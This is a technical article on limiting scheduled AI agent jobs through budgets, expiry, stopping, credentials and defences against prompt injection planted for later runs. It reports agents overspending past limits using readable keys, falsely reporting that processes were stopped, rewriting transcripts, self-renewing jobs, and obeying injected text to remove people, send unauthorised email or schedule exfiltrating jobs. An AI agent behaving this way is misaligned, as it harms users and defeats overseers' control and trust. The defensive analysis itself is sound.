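A spending alert notifies someone, but spending continues until that person acts, whereas a hard limit blocks the next run. The difference is large when runs grow exponentially. If jobs double every hour, each hour costs about as much as all the earlier hours combined. An alert at 80% of the budget then leaves at most an hour to act before the next round of runs brings spending to about 160%.

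Lambda both blocks the invocation and sends a notice, but the notice can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive by email and on the dashboard. That is long enough for the number of jobs to grow eightfold if it doubles every hour. In the Codex case, the bill passed the limit even though alerts were in place.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose projects where such reports existed, so the collection doesn't show how common overruns are. Nothing prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid.

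Khan then gave several kinds of limit the same task, a retry loop with a cap of about half a cent:

| Kind of limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Cap on the number of calls | Spent up to 1,395% of the cap |
| Check on cost after each call | Let one call go over, then stopped |
| Estimate of cost before each call | Never went over |

The number of calls is a poor measure of cost because calls differ so much in length. The third method reserves the most a call could cost, blocks the call if the budget can't cover that amount, and returns the unused amount afterward. Its reservations are cautious, and Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Some models also bill for hidden reasoning that the estimate can't bound, so for those models Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own controls.

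Reserving money before a call prevents overspending only if runs make their reservations one at a time. Khan had several agents check a shared budget at the same moment, without a lock to make them take turns. Each found enough money left, and together they overspent in all 30 trials. With a lock on the same counter, they never overspent. Agents also check the budget simultaneously when several scheduled jobs are due at the same time.

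An agent scheduler that refuses a run should record it as refused and drop it. If the scheduler instead counts the run as missed and makes it up later, it can create a new loop. Similarly, when AWS Lambda blocks a message from a queue, the queue retries the message up to its own limit and then moves it to a separate queue for failures. AWS warns against letting that second queue start the same function, which would also create a loop.

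The Codex and AI Scientist cases show that the limit also has to be outside anything the agent can edit or bypass. A counter in the harness covers only calls that pass through the harness. For other calls, either the provider has to enforce a cap on each key, or the keys have to be stored where the agent cannot read them. Whether holding a key gives an agent permission to spend is a separate question, but the limit shouldn't depend on the agent answering it correctly.

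### Limits for the programmer's request

Suppose the harness limits her request to one million tokens, three live triggers and a generation number of 2. Three triggers are enough for the ten-minute job, the watcher and the morning run.

At 100,000 tokens a check, the job that runs every ten minutes would use the whole budget in 100 minutes. If the agent schedules the morning run first, the harness reserves 100,000 tokens for it, which leaves enough for nine checks. After those, the harness cancels the ten-minute job and sends the user a fixed message that needs no model call. The morning run still has its reserved tokens. A watcher in place of the ten-minute job would use very little of the budget.

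The morning run is generation 2, so it cannot schedule anything. Its stored prompt already included that instruction, and the harness now enforces it. If the tests are still waiting at nine, the agent can only report that, and she decides whether to spend another day's budget watching them.

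## Ending a schedule: expiry, renewal and stopping

A budget ends a job when the allowance runs out, whether or not anyone still needs the job. A check that uses little of its budget can run for months after the reason for it has gone, so each schedule also needs its own rule for when to end.

### Expiry as a lease

Designers of file servers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A server that lets a client computer keep a copy of a file has to get that client's approval before changing the file, and the client may have crashed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) limits the client's right of approval to a fixed term, such as ten seconds. If the client stops responding, the server waits until the term ends and then makes the change, without having to find out what went wrong.

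A trigger's permission to start runs can expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

Recurring jobs in Claude Code now expire seven days after they are created. In March 2026 the limit was three days, according to the blog post *Claude Code Deep Dive*. Under both limits, a job runs one last time and then deletes itself.

For example, the programmer's ten-minute check might start at six in the evening. The tests finish 14 hours later, but the agent fails to cancel the check and she leaves the session open. The costs below assume 100,000 tokens a run, at the price the OpenClaw user paid for heartbeats.

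| | Three-day expiry | Seven-day expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Runs before the job dies | 432 | 1,008 |
| Runs after the tests have finished | 348 | 924 |
| Total cost | $270 | $630 |

The longer term lets a forgotten job run more than twice as long, but long jobs need fewer renewals. A job that should last 30 days now needs four renewals instead of nine. Gray and Cheriton weighed the same tradeoff. In their measurements of one client's file traffic, a ten-second term already removed about 90% of the extra messages, so longer terms gained little.

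Seven days also has a practical advantage, which Anthropic may or may not have intended. A job created on a Thursday afternoon used to end on Sunday afternoon, when the user was probably away. It now ends the following Thursday afternoon, when the user is more likely to see the last run.

Expiry matters more than it did in March, when closing a Claude Code session deleted its jobs. Claude Code now restores most unexpired jobs when the user resumes the session, so resuming an old conversation can also restart a forgotten check.

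### Who may renew

In Gray and Cheriton's design, the client renews its own lease. This is safe because the main danger is a crashed client, and a crashed client can't renew anything. But an agent can cause trouble even when it is working normally, by renewing a job that nobody needs.

Anthropic advises cancelling and recreating a job that should outlast its expiry. The agent has the tools for both steps and can create a job without the user's permission. If the stored prompt includes "keep this check going until the tests pass", the agent could replace the job every week indefinitely. Expiry therefore limits the damage from a forgotten job, but it doesn't prevent an agent from repeatedly renewing one.

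A generation limit does, if the harness counts each renewal as a new scheduling decision. When only the job's own runs renew it,

longest life without a person = generation limit × expiry period

With a limit of 2 and a seven-day expiry, the check ends within 14 days. The harness also has to count any edit that moves the end date toward the limit, or the agent can get around the limit by extending the job instead of creating a new one.

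Requiring a person to renew a schedule is a stronger check, but it takes attention. OpenAI automatically pauses some inactive ChatGPT tasks, though it doesn't define "inactive". Unlike deleting a task, pausing it keeps the prompt and schedule, and the user can resume it from the task list. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) suggests asking the user again about any schedule that a resumed session restores. That seems a good time to ask, since the user has just returned to the work.

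A third method is to check for evidence that the task is still live. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, scheduled workflows in a public repository stop automatically after 60 days without repository activity. While the project is active, nobody has to confirm that the schedule should continue. But a job may be able to produce the evidence itself. *Keepalive Workflow*, an add-on for GitHub, makes an empty commit when the last one is 50 days old to keep the schedule from lapsing.

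People install that add-on deliberately, but an agent could get the same result by accident. If the programmer's agent answers review comments, its own replies and commits make the pull request look active. The evidence has to be something the job cannot create, such as a commit or comment from someone else.

The harness could renew her check daily as long as the pull request is open and the tests on her commit are unfinished. After a week, it would ask her whether to continue. The agent could recommend an extension but not grant one.

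### Alarms that rarely go off

Expiry can also end monitoring that somebody depends on. Microsoft's Power Automate turns off automated workflows, called flows, that have not triggered for a long time. The forum thread *Can anyone tell me what's the limitation on a free Microsoft power automate account?* reproduces the limits for free and Microsoft 365 plans. After 90 days without a successful trigger, the flow's creator gets an email. If the creator does nothing for another 30 days, Microsoft turns the flow off and emails them again.

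Microsoft's rule turns off a flow after 60 days without a run. In Fredrik_Olofsso's thread *Disable flow auto off after 60 days with no runs*, a user called bmartindcs explained the problem with this. That user's flows raise an alarm for an event that happens every few months at most but needs immediate action. The rule treats a working alarm that has had nothing to report the same as one that everybody has forgotten.

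The complaint is a good argument against treating a job's inactivity as evidence that it is useless. It is a weaker argument against expiry, because the user didn't ask Microsoft to drop the rule. They asked for a button in the warning email that would extend the flow by about three months, or a setting that marks a flow as rarely run.

An expiry notice should arrive while there is still time to act, and replying to it should be enough to renew the job. The last run should also report the current state and explain how to restart the check. To prompt this, the harness can add a line to that run's prompt saying that the job is ending. It should also send its own fixed message, because the last run may fail.

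How long a schedule runs before it expires can depend on what the job costs. A check that runs every ten minutes and calls a model each time should expire soon, while a watcher that costs almost nothing when idle can run much longer. An alarm that must never lapse would be better with a named owner and a regular test than with an expiry date.

### Ending when the work is done

An expiry date is a backstop. Ideally the job ends earlier, because its work is finished.

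A fixed number of runs is the simplest end condition. In Hermes, a recurring job runs until someone removes it, unless its creator sets a limit with an option such as `repeat=5`. According to Nous Research, test runs that a person starts by hand don't count toward the limit. A fixed count suits a job like "try the upload five times", but it works badly for a programmer who doesn't know how many checks her tests will need.

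Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a Claude Code command, `/goal`, that takes a condition and a maximum number of turns. Each time Claude tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends Claude back to work if it doesn't hold. The turn limit ends the run even if the condition is never met. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* also uses a separate judge, which runs as its own process and checks outside signals directly.

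A script can check the programmer's condition without a model by reading the test status. Like a watcher's condition, the condition has to cover more than success, for example "the tests have finished, or someone has closed the pull request".

A builder could also end a job after several idle wakes, but this is justified only when they mean that there is no more work to come, as with a queue that has stayed empty. On the night when the test queue is stuck, the ten-minute check finds nothing new more than 80 times in a row before the result arrives, so a limit of six idle wakes would end the job after an hour and miss the result. Idle wakes are still a good reason to lengthen the interval or ask the user.

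The agent also needs a way to end its own job. Hermes bans scheduling from scheduled runs, which also prevents a run from removing its own job once the work is done. If the operator lifts the ban, a job can remove itself and still deliver its final answer, but Hermes deletes the job's saved output. It would be safer to let any run end its own job but require permission to create another.

### Pausing, cancelling and deleting

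People also need to stop jobs that haven't reached any end condition. Hermes has four commands for this, and they differ in what they leave running:

| Action | Later runs | Run in progress | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one job | None until someone resumes it | Continues | By default, one late run starts if a scheduled time passed during the pause |
| Pause everything | No scheduled runs, but a person can still start one | Continues | Overdue work starts once someone lifts the pause |
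| Cancel a run | Continue on schedule | Stops | Earlier actions stand |
| Remove a job | None | Stops | Earlier actions stand |

Hermes's emergency stop, "Pause everything", does not stop runs already in progress, so a run that is deleting files will continue. Cancelling only that run leaves the job enabled, and a job scheduled every ten minutes will soon run again. To stop a harmful job, the operator should pause everything, cancel the run, remove the job, and only then resume the scheduler.

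Cancelling a job is a request, and its effect depends on what the job runs. If the job runs a script, Hermes ends the script and every process it started, by force if necessary. If the job runs an agent, Hermes interrupts the model at its next checkpoint. Cancelling does not retract emails the job has already sent or reverse commits it has already made.

According to OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)*, the scheduler signals the active run to stop when an operator removes a job. If the job removes itself, the run may finish, which gives the agent time to write its report.

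Some actions that seem to end a schedule only pause it or leave it running. In a Claude Code background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice at an empty prompt only detaches the user, and a self-paced loop continues. Pressing Esc before detaching stops the loop. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation pauses its scheduled task but doesn't delete the task. If the user has shared the task, copies that other people scheduled keep running in their accounts.

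If the programmer types "stop checking the tests" and the agent deletes only the ten-minute job, the watcher and the morning run remain. The harness can prevent this by labelling every trigger with the human request that led to it, so that one command stops all the triggers from that request.

### Checking that a stop worked

An agent's report that it has stopped something is weak evidence that it did. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents five times each by starting background processes and trying to stop them. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running every time. Codex stopped the right process. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The tests did not use scheduled jobs, but watchers are also background processes.

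The researchers also found that Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own session transcripts when permission checks were off. Wherever possible, an operator should therefore confirm a stop from records that the agent can't change:

1. List all jobs, including paused and disabled ones. OpenClaw leaves disabled jobs out of its list unless the operator adds `--all`, and Claude Code has a separate list for each session.
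2. Find any jobs that the stopped job created. Deleting the parent doesn't delete them, so the harness needs its own record of which run created each job.
3. Check that the current run has ended. Hermes adds a "cancelled" row to the job's history once it has.
4. Search the operating system's process list for commands that the runs started. In Li and colleagues' test, the surviving process was no longer attached to Claude Code, so looking only under the agent would miss it. The endless scripts that Shapira and colleagues saw an agent create would also outlast a deleted cron job.
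5. Look for anything that could start the work again, such as the system's own cron table, a pending retry or an instruction in a heartbeat checklist. The scheduler that restarts the loop in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* works only during active hours, so a session killed at night could return in the morning.
6. Restart the agent, resume the session and list the jobs again, in case the harness restores one.
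7. Wait until the next run would have started, then check the model provider's usage records and the logs of the services involved. A ten-minute job in Claude Code can run up to five minutes late, so this takes at least 15 minutes. For a daily job it takes more than a day.
8. Write down what the runs already did, and reverse by hand whatever needs reversing. If a process might still be running somewhere, revoke its access as well.

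## Deciding what permissions a later run carries

The last step in making sure a job has stopped is revoking its access, which requires knowing what access it has. The programmer's morning run has to read test results from the service that hosts her code, and she won't be there to sign in. The harness therefore has to hold a credential that works without her, and the builder has to decide how much of the credential's access each run gets.

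### Credentials that work without the user

The simplest credential is a static key, a long string that the user copies from a service into a file or a secret store. Anyone who has the key can use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's standards. Its draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) advises against static keys for agents. A static key doesn't show who is using it, usually lasts a long time and is hard to replace. The Codex session that worked past its subscription limit used a key from a file it could read. Anyone who uses a Claude Code cloud environment can see its variables, so Anthropic recommends storing keys as network secrets instead.

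A service account gives the agent its own login, with rights that an administrator chooses. This suits work that belongs to a team, such as a nightly check for outdated software libraries, because the job keeps running after the person who set it up leaves, though a forgotten job also keeps running. The account may also have rights that the person requesting a job doesn't have, so the harness has to check that person's rights as well as the agent's.

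With delegated permission, the user lends the agent part of her own access. The usual method is OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without their password. The agent gets a token limited to what she approved, and she can withdraw it without changing her password.

### From consent to a run three weeks later

Suppose the programmer's team puts her change on hold until a release three weeks away, and the agent schedules one run for that morning to check the tests again. With OAuth, the steps are:

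1. The harness opens the code host's authorization page in her browser, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes.
2. She signs in and approves. The harness never receives her password.
3. The page sends her browser back to the harness with a short authorization code. The harness exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token, and proves its own identity in the same request.
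4. The harness puts the refresh token in secure storage and saves the trigger with only a reference to it.
5. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The refresh token remains in storage for the three weeks.
6. When the trigger fires, the harness sends the refresh token and its own credentials to the authorization server. If her consent still stands, the server returns a new access token.
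7. The model requests a tool call, the harness attaches the access token, and the code host checks the token before it answers.

Kasselman and colleagues rule out giving the model any of these credentials, because text it reads could trick it into disclosing them. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that hold the credentials and give callers only an opaque reference.

| Credential | Where it sits | What ends it |
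|---|---|---|
| Authorization code | Passes through the browser to the harness | Its first use, or about ten minutes |
| Access token | The harness's memory during a run | Expiry, or revocation if the service checks for it |
| Refresh token | The vault | Withdrawn consent, revocation by an administrator, replacement by a newer token or, with some providers, long disuse |
| The agent's own credential | The platform that runs the harness | Expiry, after which the platform renews it |

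Withdrawing consent may not stop a run that has already started. A service can check a signed access token without contacting the authorization server, so it may accept the token until it expires. If a run gets a one-hour token at 9:00 and the user withdraws consent at 9:05, the run could continue until 10:00. The service can avoid this by checking the token with the authorization server on every request, which adds traffic.

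Many servers also issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If two jobs due at nine both send the same refresh token, the second sends one that has already been cancelled. A strict server treats that as a sign of theft and ends the whole grant, so both jobs lose access until the user consents again. The harness should let only one process refresh at a time, just as runs need a lock on a shared budget. A crash can also cut off access if it happens after the server replaces the token but before the harness saves the new one. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a profile for agents that includes safe rotation of refresh tokens.

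Under durable execution, if the program fetches the access token in a logged step before the three-week wait, replay will return the same token, which will have expired long before, and the log will contain a copy of it. The program should fetch the token after the wait, inside the step that uses it.

### What changes before the run starts

A run can have a valid token and still be inappropriate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that was right at one point and later becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous. Token expiry prevents only part of this, because a token can stay valid after its task ends or expire before the task is finished.

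In three weeks the programmer may leave the team, change roles or withdraw her consent. She may also connect new services to her agent for unrelated work. According to *Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), even when nothing has changed, the agent's credentials at the time of the run establish that some agent may act, but not that this particular action is within the limits the person set earlier.

The builder can give the run the permissions that existed when the agent scheduled it, those that exist when it fires, or only those on both lists. If C is the set of permissions at creation and F the set at firing, the last rule is

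permissions of the run = C ∩ F

Suppose the programmer has moved to another team by the release date. She can still read and comment on the old repository but can't push code to it. She has also connected the agent to her new team's chat.

| Permission | At creation (C) | At firing (F) | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on the pull request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
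| Push code to her branch | Yes | No | No |
| Post in the new team's chat | No | Yes | No |

If the tests have failed, a run with the frozen permissions could try to push a fix to a codebase she no longer works on. A code host that checks her current rights would refuse a push made with her delegated token but accept one from a service account that nobody had updated. The advantage of freezing is that the run has exactly the permissions she could review when the agent created the job.

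If the run uses the permissions in effect when it fires, it can't push, and it would have no permissions at all if the user had withdrawn consent. But it could post the old project's test failure in her new team's chat, because when she connected the chat for other work, every existing job gained access to it.

If the run gets only the permissions on both lists, it reads the results and comments on the pull request. This seems the best default, though it will sometimes stop a job for no good reason. For example, if the company moves the repository to a new address, C lists the old address and F lists the new one, so the two lists have nothing in common. The harness should then show her which permission is missing and let her approve the new one, instead of starting a run that can't do its job.

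The lists should name individual tools, since a permission to "use the chat connection" can grow when the provider adds a tool to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers a system called ETDI, in which each tool's provider signs a numbered version of the tool's definition, including the permissions it needs. A harness could record those versions with the job and treat a new version as a new permission.

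A scheduled run should get only permissions that the run scheduling it had, even if that run was itself scheduled. Otherwise an agent in a read-only session could schedule a run with write access and use it to make changes.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies a similar principle to single actions. Its system, AgentBound, checks each action against the access the user delegated, the rules the owner has signed, and the target site's description of what the action does. The most restrictive verdict applies, and a person who approves an action can't extend the delegated access. For periodic jobs, AgentBound adds a standing delegation whose runs follow the owner's current rules, so the owner can tighten the rules without recreating the job.

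### What scheduled runs get today

Anthropic's Claude Code cloud tasks include all of the user's connectors by default. These link to services such as Slack and Google Drive, and a run can use them to write as well as read. A user who wants to grant less access has to remove connectors one by one. The list of connectors seems to be set when the task is created, and the access behind each connector when the task runs. The result is close to the rule of granting only the permissions that exist at both times. But the starting list is very broad, so the programmer's test check would start with access to her email if she had connected it.

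Whatever the run does through these connections appears under her name, including commits and chat messages. Someone reading the pull request couldn't tell whether she or the scheduled run had written a comment.

Anthropic has changed how these runs handle approval. In April 2026 it described cloud tasks as running without permission prompts, and in its July documentation runs still had no approval prompts. Runs now normally start in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Some actions still prompt the user, for instance when the user has written a rule that requires asking. A run also prompts after repeated blocks. It then waits until someone opens its session and answers.

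When a trigger fires, Anthropic has the run treat the stored prompt as its assignment, but not as consent for any action. This matters when an agent creates its own trigger, because the agent also writes the prompt. Without the rule, it could add "the user has approved merging this" and give its own later run permission to merge.

The limit on pushing code is weaker. In April, Claude could push only to branches whose names began with `claude/` unless the user lifted the restriction for a repository. The current version pushes to `claude/` branches unless the stored prompt names another branch, and Anthropic points users to GitHub's branch protection for a firm limit. That protection depends on the user's GitHub access, so a rule that the user's account can bypass won't stop a run that uses that account.

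A cloud task skips its runs if the GitHub connection has expired, and it turns off after 72 hours without a connection. Other permission failures are harder to notice. A run can end as "Succeeded" even though the network blocked its requests or a connector's tools were missing, and the user has to read the transcript to find out.

According to Anthropic, desktop tasks, which run on the user's own computer, each have their own permission mode, or follow her general Claude Code settings if she doesn't choose one. Rules in her settings file that allow certain actions also apply, so a rule she adds for other work presumably applies to her existing tasks. When a run needs approval, it stalls until she answers. Later runs could then be skipped, because the task history lists an unfinished previous run as one reason for a skip.

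To keep scheduled runs from stalling at permission prompts, Anthropic suggests that the user start a test run and choose "always allow" at each prompt. The task's page lists these approvals, and the user can revoke them there. The method is practical, but the user approves each action once, while watching a test, and the approval then covers runs that nobody is watching. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that too many approval requests lead people to grant broad permissions of this kind.

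Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT use connected apps with the permissions that the user or a workspace administrator has granted. According to OpenAI, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may need approval, and if it does, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Someone who schedules a copy of a shared task uses their own connections, because the shared link doesn't include the creator's credentials.

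Codex automations use the user's default sandbox settings, which limit what commands can access. Under the workspace-write setting, a command fails if it tries to change files outside the project or use the network. A command that fetches the programmer's test status from a remote service would therefore fail unless she had written a rule allowing it. Where company policy permits, OpenAI runs automations with the approval policy set to "never", so an action outside the limits fails instead of waiting for someone to approve it. A user who switches the default to full access for an afternoon and forgets to switch back would presumably give that night's automations full access too.

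| Product | Connections | Permission mode | When approval is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud task | All connectors, unless the user removes some | Auto mode if available | A classifier decides most cases; some prompts wait |
| Claude Code desktop task | The user's local files and tools | Set for each task, or the user's general settings | The run stalls |
| ChatGPT scheduled task | Connected apps | Permissions granted to each app | The task pauses |
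| Codex automation | The plugins and skills available to Codex | The user's default sandbox | The action fails, where policy allows |

For the morning test check, failing is better than waiting for permission, as long as the agent reports the failure. If a permission prompt appears at nine and someone answers it at noon, the run continues with three-hour-old information. Waiting suits work that is still worth doing later, such as sending a report the agent has already written.

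Finding the problem before the run starts is better still. Hermes checks a job's setup before calling the model, including whether the model provider's key is available and whether the connections the job names still work. If a service has revoked its credentials, Hermes blocks the run and sends one alert. Nous Research notes that a misconfigured job uses no tokens as a result. The check doesn't show whether the programmer would still want the job, but it prevents a run from stopping halfway for lack of a credential.

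### A token for one job

These products mostly set permissions for a user, an app or a whole sandbox. A narrower design gives each job its own permit and has the harness refuse everything else. For the run three weeks away, the permit might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The programmer |
| Agent | The coding agent's own identifier |
| Job | The trigger, and the request that led to it |
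| Tools | Read test results; send her a message |
| Target | This pull request, at this commit |
| Valid | From 9:00 to 11:00 on release day, for one run |
| Spending | 100,000 tokens |

OAuth tokens can already carry several of these fields. Kasselman and colleagues describe tokens in which one field identifies the agent and another identifies the user, and services use both to decide what to allow. Scopes can name the tools. But according to *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ordinary scopes can't express limits such as a maximum number of requests, an amount of data or a time of day. Another layer has to enforce the spending limit and the two-hour window. The harness can do this if every action goes through it and the agent can't find another credential.

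Someone also has to choose the permissions. Several systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* match a task's description against the available scopes and issue a token with the closest ones. This choice may depend on a model and could be wrong. One of these systems, CAPMAS, uses a token that its holder can narrow but not widen, so agents can't add permissions to a poor choice as they pass the token along. For a scheduled job, the harness can reduce the risk further by showing the programmer the chosen permissions while she is still there.

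*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to risk for high-stakes tasks. For example, a later run could have standing permission to read test results but need a new grant each time it pushes code.

When the run starts, the harness can use token exchange, an existing OAuth extension, to swap the programmer's token for a narrower one that fits the job. The new token can identify both her and the agent acting for her. Companies have begun to sell this for agents. Cyber Jack (2026) reported in November, in *FusionAuth Adds OAuth Controls for Customer AI Agents*, that the login software FusionAuth had added token exchange to limit what customers' agents may do and to preserve audit records.

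Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which a service can use internally after it accepts a request. Each token covers a single transaction with fixed details, so someone who steals one from a log can't use it to buy something else or change the amount.

Giving agents their own identities helps the services they use. Chen and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose research agent downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription. The database mistakes the traffic for an attack and locks his account, which stops both the agent and Charlie. If the agent had its own identity, the database could slow it down without blocking Charlie. Kasselman and colleagues would give every agent exactly one stable identifier and short-lived credentials that prove it. An identifier for the agent alone doesn't distinguish a run the programmer started from one the agent scheduled,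 so the permit above also includes the job.

If the run needs something outside its permit, it can ask the user through a separate channel. In a protocol called CIBA, the agent sends its request to the identity provider, which prompts the user on her phone and issues a token if she approves. Kasselman and colleagues argue that a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough, because the authorization server has to issue the new permission. They also acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task.

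### What is standard and what is still a proposal

The IETF has published standards for OAuth 2.0, token exchange and token revocation, and the OpenID Foundation has standardized CIBA. Work on agents specifically is at an earlier stage, and *AI Identity*, from April 2026, found no standard ready for production.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. An IETF working group on identities for software has adopted it under a new name and is developing it, but it is not a standard. It explains how to combine existing protocols and proposes no new ones. The drafts by Chen and colleagues, Kumar and Yossif are proposals that their writers submitted themselves. So is the IETF draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), which combines several OAuth extensions with evidence of the user's consent.

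Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that the authorization request name the agent, so that the user would consent to that particular agent. The last version of the proposal, by Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), expired in February 2026.

The IETF's OAuth group spent part of the autumn asking whether its assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement (Flanagan, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, 2026). Agent identity was still a recurring subject at the IETF's San Francisco meeting (Flanagan, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026).

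The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026). Earlier that month, NIST had published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST staff followed up with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). None of this imposes requirements on products yet.

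The Model Context Protocol is a widely used way to connect agents to tools. Its July 2026 version made six refinements to how it uses OAuth and a related login standard, some of them for long-lived workflows, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

The most important thing missing for scheduled runs is a way to revoke everything that belongs to one task. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to plan a picnic. She should be able to say "Cancel the picnic planning" and end all of that task's permissions and pending actions without affecting the assistant's other work. OAuth's revocation standard covers one token at a time, so the application has to keep its own record of which tokens belong to which task.

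*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should also stop pending automated execution. A harness that already labels every trigger with the human request behind it can label tokens the same way. When the programmer cancels a request, the harness can delete the triggers and revoke the tokens labeled with that request, and stop any run in progress. If two jobs share a token, the harness should revoke it only when neither needs it, which is a good reason to give each job its own token.

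## Guarding against instructions planted for a later run

A token for one job limits what the morning run can do, but within those limits the run follows its stored prompt. Suppose the programmer's project is open source, so anyone can comment on her pull request. While checking the tests in the evening, her agent reads a stranger's comment and copies part of it into the prompt for the morning run. At nine, the harness gives that prompt to a fresh model as its assignment, and the model can't tell the stranger's words from hers.

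Prompt injection is text from an outside source that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The text usually takes effect in the run that reads it, but that run can instead save it in a trigger, heartbeat checklist, memory file or skill, and a later run then acts on it. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) call such a route a sleeper channel in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*.

The delay makes the problem harder to notice. In the evening, the comment appears in the conversation under the stranger's name, and the programmer may be watching. By morning, the prompt contains the comment's text without the name, the stranger may have deleted the original, and nobody is watching. The later run may also have more access. An agent might read a public comment in a restricted session and leave text for a session that can send email and push code. If the trigger recurs, the text takes effect every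 time it fires.

With heartbeats, this can happen without a new trigger. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that OpenClaw-style heartbeats run in the same session as the user's conversation and don't appear in the chat by default. Text from an email the agent read at 3 a.m. can therefore still be in its context when the user gives it an instruction at 9 a.m.

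### What researchers found

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that text in a calendar invitation could steer Google's Gemini assistant when the user later asked about upcoming events. Google added protections after they reported the attack.

In a test of OpenClaw agents by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who didn't own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The link led to an online document that the researcher could still edit. After later edits, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with other agents without being told to.

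This is one case, and Ash acted after people prompted it to consult the document, not on a schedule. But an agent in the same study refused more than 14 variations of a message that falsely claimed authority. The agents could recognize an obvious injection, while Ash accepted rules from a document it had helped to write.

Larger tests show a similar gap between immediate and delayed attacks. In *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) built 339 attacks that plant text in an agent's working files over several steps that each look harmless. In a simulated OpenClaw workspace, these attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time against GPT-5.4. Attacks from older benchmarks, which don't depend on saved files, almost never succeeded against the same model.

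Memory systems are vulnerable too. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) ran 155 multi-session cases on five of them and found all five susceptible, though the consequences varied a lot. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models store false memories about a user, which could influence later sessions.

Maloyan and Namiot tested scheduling directly by giving a model a memory note that came from an outsider's email, followed by the owner's request to set up the check the email had mentioned. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created a scheduled job that would report to the outsider's address, even though the prompt included OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. In a two-stage version, the outsider succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These results show that the warning can fail, but not how often this would happen in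 practice, because the trials used one unnamed model and one scenario.

Better models only partly solve this. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also notes that attackers who adapt to a defence have reached success rates above 80%, and recommends hard limits on tools wherever the owner couldn't accept the damage from a successful attack.

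### Flaws that OpenClaw fixed

OpenClaw is supposed to lower a heartbeat run's rights when untrusted content wakes it. In April 2026, it fixed two cases where this didn't happen. Before version 2026.4.14, runs woken by an outside service could keep rights close to the owner's, according to GitHub's advisory on OpenClaw (2026). Another GitHub advisory covers runs that started when a background command finished. Before version 2026.4.10, OpenClaw could miss untrusted text in the command's output.

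According to Corgea's advisory on OpenClaw, when an outside event triggered a cron run, OpenClaw could record the run's output as a trusted system event. Untrusted text could therefore be treated as trusted after a single run. Version 2026.4.20 fixed this labelling error.

The same release fixed a flaw that exposed the agent's own settings. According to OSV's advisory on OpenClaw, a model influenced by planted text could save changes to protected settings, including the sandbox policy, if it had access to the owner's configuration tool. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* attributes a flaw of this kind to a list of forbidden settings that developers kept by hand. The software gained new settings that they didn't add to the list. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* states that the tool can no longer write settings. An agent can still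 request changes through a separate tool, and with full access it needs no approval for them.

Several of these flaws arose because the software checked for known dangerous cases and the developers had missed some. It would be safer to list the trusted cases and treat everything else as untrusted.

The fixes don't stop an agent from following a planted instruction using permissions it already has. OpenClaw treats a vulnerability report as out of scope if the attack consists only of prompt injection and bypasses no security boundary, so preventing these attacks is up to whoever set up the agent.

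### Labels that stay with stored text

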